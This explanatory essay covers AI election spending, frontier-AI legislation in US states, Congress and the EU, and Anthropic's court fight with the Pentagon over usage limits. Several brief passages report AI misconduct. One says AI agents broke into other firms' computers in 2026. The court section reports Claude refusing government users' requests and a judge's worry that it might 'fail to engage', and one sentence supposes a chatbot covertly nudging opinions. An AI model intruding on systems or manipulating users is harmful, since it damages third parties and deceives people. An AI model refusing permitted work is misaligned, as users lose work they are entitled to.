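Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Citation Needed noted that one of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, is also Fairshake's spokesperson. The network's main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity have also contributed. The network wants light federal regulation that would override state AI laws. It spends through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission.

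Like Fairshake, the super PAC planned to campaign on issues other than its donors' industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the group's advertisements would discuss issues like immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant never mentioning AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, separately announced $65 million for two super PACs that work on state elections.

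Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, co-founded it, and it too has an arm for each party. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson told CNBC that he would accept a sufficiently comprehensive federal standard to replace those laws.

Anthropic is the network's best-known funder. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026). The nonprofit had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to CNBC, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that half of its donations had come from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's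 chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own, and that the company stipulated that its money must not go to elections. A restriction like this has less effect than it appears to, because money given for one purpose frees other money for another. Public First Action does not publish a list of its donors, so outsiders cannot check how much difference the restriction made.

Both networks therefore depend on people with a financial interest in AI. The researcher Molly White told WYSU that the antagonism between the networks mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Legislators who want strict rules now have a wealthy ally, but that ally's main funder would have to obey those rules and might prefer some to others.

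### The New York primary

The two networks fought their most expensive battle over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable AI models. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a Manhattan district so heavily Democratic that the party's primary, the vote to choose its candidate, effectively decides who wins the seat.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, even though it supported the final version of the RAISE Act. According to CNBC, the network opposed him largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded the legislature to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties before she signed the bill. CNBC did not report whether industry pressure led to those changes. If it did, the industry got more from that private negotiation than it could have got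 from the election, since the law was already in place.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, 35% to 39%, although by each estimate cited here, outside AI groups spent at least one and a half times as much supporting him as opposing him. Many people took his loss as proof that AI money could end a career, and Bores blamed AI "oligarchs". UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarised a later CNBC analysis of election filings, reported about $15 million spent for him and $8.3 million against. Sledge put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which would leave about $13 million for Bores after subtracting the $8.3 million against him. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article based on Politico's reporting, gave figures of $19 million for him and $8 million against, apparently because it included supporters outside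 the Public First network.

Bores, a legislator the AI industry disliked, lost by four points to Lasher. The industry's attacks may have caused his defeat, or the district may have preferred Lasher for reasons unconnected with AI. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The race therefore does not show that voters rejected a candidate for wanting to regulate AI, or that the side with more money wins.

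### The November results

After the primaries, both networks became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First.

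These records mostly reflect how each network chose its candidates. A super PAC that gives only to certain winners will have a perfect record and no effect on who sits in Congress. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Leading the Future mostly lost the races where it took risks. Its Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Republicans in Montana and North Carolina also lost after receiving more than $500,000 each. Republicans backed by Public First did badly too, but the group helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener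 of California, who had both written major state AI laws.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, and spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns. About $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and the AI money included Public First's as well as Leading the Future's. The total is therefore much better evidence about Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, than about the AI companies that oppose regulation.

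### Why the totals differ

News organisations published totals for AI election spending that range from $44 million to well over $100 million. Most of the disagreement comes from when they stopped counting and which groups they included:

| Count | Up to | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC | end of June | the two largest networks | at least $44 million |
| CNBC, via UA.News | 20 October | AI groups on both sides, federal candidates | $78.5 million |
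| The Intercept | late October | the two largest networks, federal candidates | $59.2 million |
| White | 3 November | all AI super PACs she tracks, federal candidates | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | after the election | the two largest networks, partly by their own account | at least $117 million |

The Intercept's total is lower than CNBC's from about the same date because it leaves out smaller groups, most of which seem to have favoured regulation. White's scope and total were both close to CNBC's. The last figure is probably so much higher because it includes spending missing from federal reports on House and Senate races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds's run for governor of Florida.

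Counts of Leading the Future's spending on primaries alone are close. CNBC counted $24 million by the end of June and about $26 million by 20 October. TechCrunch counted $27.38 million after the election, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Supporters of stronger regulation spent more than their opponents on every count that separates the two camps over the whole campaign.

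### Did the money fail, or did it frighten people?

The most common view after November was that AI money had failed because voters disliked AI. Exit polls give this view a good deal of support. Two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. Some donors seem to have reached the same view early. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

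But 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans in general, and most of the losing candidates backed by AI money were Republicans, whichever network paid. Graham might have lost even without Leading the Future's money. Voters also couldn't punish a candidate for the money unless they knew its source, which the advertisements were designed not to reveal.

Another view is that the money was meant to influence legislators who never appeared in an advertisement. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Kalla and Broockman had explained years earlier why a study that looks only at money spent would miss this effect. They compared such a study to a police force that decides guns hardly matter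 in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. If a state legislator read about the $8 million and quietly dropped an AI bill, the attack on Bores worked regardless of what happened to him.

The public signs of fear are weak, however. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded the day after the New York primary that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were far from silenced. Many more campaigned on the issue in the autumn. Public First's spending may have reassured them that they would not face an attack alone. Even beneficiaries of the industry's money felt free to disagree with it. Donalds, for example, came out in favour of state AI regulation that Leading the Future's donors opposed. But these cases cannot show how many others kept quiet out of fear.

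The safe-seat money may also have had the more modest aim of winning a few allies who can block regulation. Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that such allies may be as useful as ones who can pass laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded his opponents after the election, so 41 senators can block one. The Democrats' 56 seats will not be enough on their own. The same rule works against Leading the Future when it asks Congress to override state laws, because it then needs 60 votes itself.

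Researchers could test whether voters punished candidates backed by AI money by revealing who had paid for an advertisement to a random half of a sample of voters and seeing whether this lowered their support for the candidate. Comparing the candidates Leading the Future backed with similar candidates it did not back would be easier but less convincing, because the network chose whom to back.

If election spending deters legislators, the effect should appear even among those whom neither network spent money for or against. Retiring members have nothing to fear from a super PAC, so they should have sponsored AI bills more readily than similar colleagues who were running again, and the gap should have opened after August 2025 and widened after the attack on Bores. Voters who want regulation would give the colleagues a reason to sponsor more bills, so a gap in the opposite direction would mean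 that members feared voters more than donors. Primary dates allow a sharper test, because Leading the Future spent mostly in primaries, which states hold at different times between March and September. A member in a safe seat who has just won a primary is out of danger for nearly two years, while voters' opinions are the same as the week before. If such members began signing on to AI bills soon after their primaries, in June in one state and in August in another, the change would be hard to explain without the money.

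## When legislators act against an industry, and their record on AI

Legislators who take on a rich industry run a risk that is easier to justify when many voters care about the issue. Political scientists use the term salience for how much attention an issue gets from voters. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made rules on hostile takeovers. Few voters followed the subject, and the managers of large companies usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. They relied on lobbying, their expertise, and seats in the informal groups that drafted the rules. They had more trouble over executive pay, which voters did follow.

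Often a disaster draws attention to an industry. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time. The timing matters because the industry has no chance to give its own account first. Legislators also find it easier to act when an industry is divided, since some of its own experts will tell them that a rule is workable. It is easier, too, when the harmful product has a substitute, because companies and customers have less to give up.

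### Thalidomide, tobacco and ozone

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on American drug companies, mostly about their prices. He introduced a bill in 1961, but by June 1962 a Senate committee had removed much of what the companies disliked. On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. Doctors abroad had prescribed it to pregnant women, and thousands of their babies were born with missing or malformed limbs. A German doctor, Widukind Lenz, had warned about the drug in November 1961. Congress then strengthened Kefauver's bill and passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

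The law's main new requirement was that companies prove a drug worked before selling it. That would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Kelsey had held the drug back under a 1938 law, which Congress had passed after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a bill that was largely about something else because that bill happened to be ready. Kefauver's attempt to limit drug patents, which threatened profits most, still failed.

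Legislators took far longer to act against tobacco. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and it was front-page news. Congress responded in 1965 by requiring a mild warning label. The same law stopped states from requiring a stronger one, and for several years it kept the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from requiring warnings in advertisements. Cigarette advertisements left television and radio in 1971. The FDA tried to regulate tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it that power. Congress gave the FDA that power in June 2009.

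The public had known about the danger for 45 years by then. But tobacco never caused a sudden disaster, because its victims died one at a time, decades after their first cigarette. Most smokers did not want a substitute, and legislators from tobacco-growing states defended the crop. The industry split only near the end, when Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, backed the 2009 law. Its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead, an effect Stigler would have predicted. Taxes, lawsuits and local bans on indoor smoking also served as safeguards. They did much to reduce smoking before the 2009 law, and the share of American adults who smoked fell by about half between 1965 and 2009.

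Governments acted on a forecast to protect the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, where cheap substitutes existed. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, and progress stalled until British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in May 1985.

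The main American industry group accepted international limits the following year. Its members feared a national law that would bind them but not their European competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, also expected it could sell substitutes once governments restricted CFCs. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The protocol took effect in January 1989, and governments later tightened it from a 50% cut to a full phase-out.

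All three cases ended in a law, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a disaster or a divided industry fails to produce one. They do suggest that public attention is not enough, because tobacco had it from the start, and that legislators can act before the harm is certain, at least if the industry has something else to sell.

### California and New York

The first American bills on frontier AI did not follow a disaster. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote to keep people from using the most expensive models to carry out major cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. They would also have needed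 a way to turn off the models they controlled. Wiener had softened the bill that August, partly in response to Anthropic, by dropping a planned state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley had fought the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Some prominent Democrats and academics had also opposed it, for their own reasons.

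Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. So his objection to size thresholds can't have been decisive on its own. The bigger difference is that SB 53 requires much less. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but the law does not make them liable in the way SB 1047 would have. Newsom could fairly reply that if a law covers the wrong models, a duty to publish does less damage than liability. The veto looks like a real disagreement about how strict the rules should be, though the industry's lobbying may or may not have been decisive.

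New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, that version required large developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model, review them every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Violations carried fines of up to $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. The bill also banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

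Governor Kathy Hochul answered with a draft that was almost word for word SB 53, and City & State (2025) described the final deal as essentially a rewrite based on SB 53, with a few changes to strengthen it. The law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents, and it creates an oversight office. It no longer forbids releasing a dangerous model. Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reported that the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

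Hochul's stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That complaint is fair for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", and companies that operate in both states gain from similar rules. But neither point explains why the fines had to fall by 90%. City & State also reported that powerful AI developers had obtained significant changes to SB 53 before it became law. New York therefore adopted concessions that the industry had won in California, whether or not anyone lobbied Hochul for them. This is closer to weak capture than the SB 1047 veto was, but it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test without better evidence that the companies caused the changes and that the changes harmed the public.

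Other states have gone in both directions. Illinois became the first to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the Illinois negotiations as well, so the companies' involvement does not always produce the weakest rule on offer, though it may still limit how strong the rule is. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Kern observed that a federal law modelled on the New York and Illinois laws would meet less resistance from the companies because they had already helped shape the requirements.

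Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although a technology trade group had written to ask him to veto it. Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a version that relies mostly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

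### Attempts to override the states

The industry has done much worse when it has asked Congress to displace state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with his colleague Marsha Blackburn collapsed. But the opposition was real, since many Republican governors and attorneys general, and nearly all Democrats, wanted states to keep their own laws.

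President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Republicans disagreed among themselves about AI's effects on voters and children, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's has no force where it conflicts with federal regulation. By the end of November, none of this had produced a statute that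 overrides state AI laws.

The case for a single national rule is better than this record suggests. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a panel on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent state rules cost small companies the most and might drive some services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The group estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast noted in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

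Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied on the same panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. Much of the argument is about the order of events. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws with no federal law to replace them, which is hard to justify by consistency alone.

### Congress's own bills and the White House accord

Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, tried to combine federal rules and preemption in the Great American AI Act, releasing a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it up. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly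 slow process."

The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification. The commerce secretary could also order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). SB 53 includes no similar power. In return, the bill would bar states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The House had still not voted on the FRONTIER Act at the start of December.

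Committee rules explain part of the delay, but electoral calculation explains more of it. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Republican populists such as Senator Josh Hawley did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a win. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might get more credit for the result. Neither group meant to help the industry, but delay benefits an industry that prefers no law.

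Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and had been negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The talks had stalled by late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz said he was frustrated that they had no agreement. On 29 September another Democrat, Mark Warner, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, which Belmore (2026) cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

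Policy disagreement explains much of Cruz's objection, and Senate procedure explains the rest, so this was more than one senator protecting an industry or one party blocking another. Cruz has long argued that heavy regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. The next day he also blocked a bill by Blackburn, a fellow Republican, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Unanimous consent leaves no room for amendments, and senators of both parties used it to stop each other's bills that week, including one on children's safety online, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*.

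Legislators can also block a bill because they want stricter rules for the industry. The same week, Senate Democrats stopped a bill on the energy costs of data centres that had passed the House 417 to 3. It got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reported that the bill only required state regulators to consider making companies pay for new power infrastructure. The Democrats wanted to make payment compulsory.

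On the day Warner's bill failed, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems the auditor finds. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

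Trump preferred self-policing on the grounds that the United States leads in AI and should not "stifle" it. He has said this so often and so publicly that he probably believes it, though a president who hears mostly from AI executives may also have come to share their view, as Kwak thought bank regulators had come to share the banks'. The accord could still lead to a law, since its text allows that Congress might later "codify these steps", or it could make a law seem less urgent.

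A meeting in August was much more like Culpepper's quiet politics. The White House called in the leading AI companies to discuss how the government would handle frontier models, but kept the resulting rules private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. Officials and large companies could settle some of the details out of voters' sight, even in an election year full of argument about AI.

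### The European delay

The EU already had a binding law, but on 29 June 2026 the Council approved a delay to its duties for high-risk systems. Companies now have until December 2027 to comply for stand-alone systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, blamed missing technical standards and said the delay was "not about backing down", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same report mentioned lobbying by large American and European technology companies, and pressure from Washington.

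Virkkunen's explanation is largely true. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original deadline had been practically impossible to meet. But late standards explain only part of the delay. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin soon after the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council chose those dates for everyone, which gave companies certainty and also the full delay, even if the standards arrive early. Raposo (2026), by contrast, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments postponed this problem without fixing it (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*).

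The same amendments show how fast the EU can move when an issue has the public's attention. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children, which caused an international outcry. As with Kefauver's bill, legislators were already working on a suitable law when the scandal broke. They were amending the AI Act, and they added a ban on systems that produce such images without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, five months after they adopted it.

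### What the November elections changed

Voters had wanted more regulation of AI for some time, as the Annenberg survey found early in 2026, but politicians can ignore a preference that doesn't affect how people vote. The November exit polls suggest that by then the preference for regulation was affecting votes. By Crowell & Moring's count, voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

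This is high salience, but possibly for data centres rather than for harmful uses of AI. The pollsters combined AI with data centres when they asked what had influenced people's votes, so a voter angry about an electricity bill counted the same as one who feared an AI catastrophe. Salience is also specific to each issue, so a public that follows data centres closely may pay little attention to who audits a frontier model, and even less to whether a chatbot covertly nudges its users' opinions.

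The other conditions from the older cases are partly in place. The industry is divided, as the rival super PACs showed. AI agents from several companies broke into other firms' computers during 2026, which worried legislators but was not a disaster on the scale of thalidomide. A substitute product matters less for rules like those in the FRONTIER Act, because companies could go on selling their models. It would matter a great deal for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and a company whose whole business is advanced AI has nothing else to sell.

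The election has already changed the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version, which would let stricter state laws stand and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill is now stronger, but it has lost some of the Republican support it needs.

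Senate Democrats need four Republican votes to end debate on the bill. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Such majorities are possible on some AI questions. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on building permits that would also make data centre developers pay for the extra power they need. Safety rules for the models themselves have not yet faced a similar vote.

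Rivalry among Democrats could also slow Congress down. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. The states may be quicker. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and gained full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026. It would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

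### From warning to binding rule

For AI, a reasonable starting date is May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. The delays since then compare with the older cases as follows:

| Warning | Binding rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lenz on thalidomide, November 1961 | US drug law, October 1962 | 11 months |
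| Surgeon General on smoking, January 1964 | Warning labels on packets, January 1966 | 2 years |
| | FDA authority over tobacco, June 2009 | 45 years |
| Molina and Rowland on CFCs, June 1974 | US ban on most CFC sprays, late 1978 | 4 years |
| | Montreal Protocol in effect, January 1989 | 14½ years |
| AI extinction statement, May 2023 | EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
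| | California's SB 53 in effect, January 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| | New York's RAISE Act in effect, January 2027 | 3 years 7 months |
| | US federal law on frontier AI safety | none after 3½ years |

The starting date makes a large difference. Counting from 1950, when researchers published strong evidence against smoking, would add 14 years to the tobacco rows, and some people warned about AI long before 2023. The early warnings about AI and CFCs were forecasts, while Lenz and the Surgeon General described people who were already ill or injured.

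By this measure legislators have been fairly quick with AI. But the American laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish and report things, so they are more like the 1966 cigarette label than the 2009 tobacco law. Nobody knows whether stronger rules will take two more years or forty. Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and that objection applies equally to waiting three years for a federal law.

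The quickest law in the table also came after the harm. Congress took only 87 days to act once Americans had read about thalidomide, but by then thousands of children had been born with its effects. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, complained in September that Congress was waiting for documented harm from AI before acting, as it had with social media. Waiting does damage even when courts can compensate for the harm and later laws can reduce it. If the harm is a catastrophe, legislators may act only after the disaster the law was supposed to prevent.

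## When the government itself wants the use

Legislators may be slow to restrain AI companies even when they want to. When the government wants the harmful use for itself, those from the president's party also have a reason not to intervene. Opponents can sue, but people under secret surveillance usually can't prove they are being watched. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. The company that supplies the technology can also refuse, and it may be the only outsider that knows what the government has asked for.

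In 2026, Anthropic refused to accept terms that would have let the US military use its Claude models for two disputed purposes. Nobody has shown that the military used Claude for either purpose, and a Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in them. The case is therefore evidence about whether a company can keep a limit on use when a government objects, but not about whether doing so prevented harm.

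### The contract and the two limits

This account comes mostly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than the public and could, for example, use Claude in offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic always prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

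In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services.

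Two episodes made the department more suspicious. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the military would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer planning a raid would understandably not want to call a supplier first. Later, an Anthropic executive talking with a software contractor questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not point to anything the company had done to stop it.

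### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable", but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. As Lin observed, the first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security, and the second that the company was essential to it.

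Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with it. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and told him, "I think we are very close here." That same day Anthropic received two formal designations, under two different laws.

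Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the laws must go straight to an appeals court, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. The laws differ in a few words that turned out to matter a great deal:

| | Section 3252 (sensitive military systems) | Section 4713 (federal purchasing generally) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
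| What they might do | sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the government, 2 to 1 |

### Why the courts disagreed

Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. She found no sign that officials saw the company as a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the memo after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The government also changed its explanation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When the evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the military had installed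 it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. They reasoned that Anthropic does "manipulate" how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, and that Section 4713 does not require a bad motive. Katsas saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he worried that a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He also noted that Claude had more than once refused government users' requests.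 Lin had described one such episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when staff were using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant sabotage and deception, not restrictions that an American company builds in openly. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* pointed out that the same reading could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

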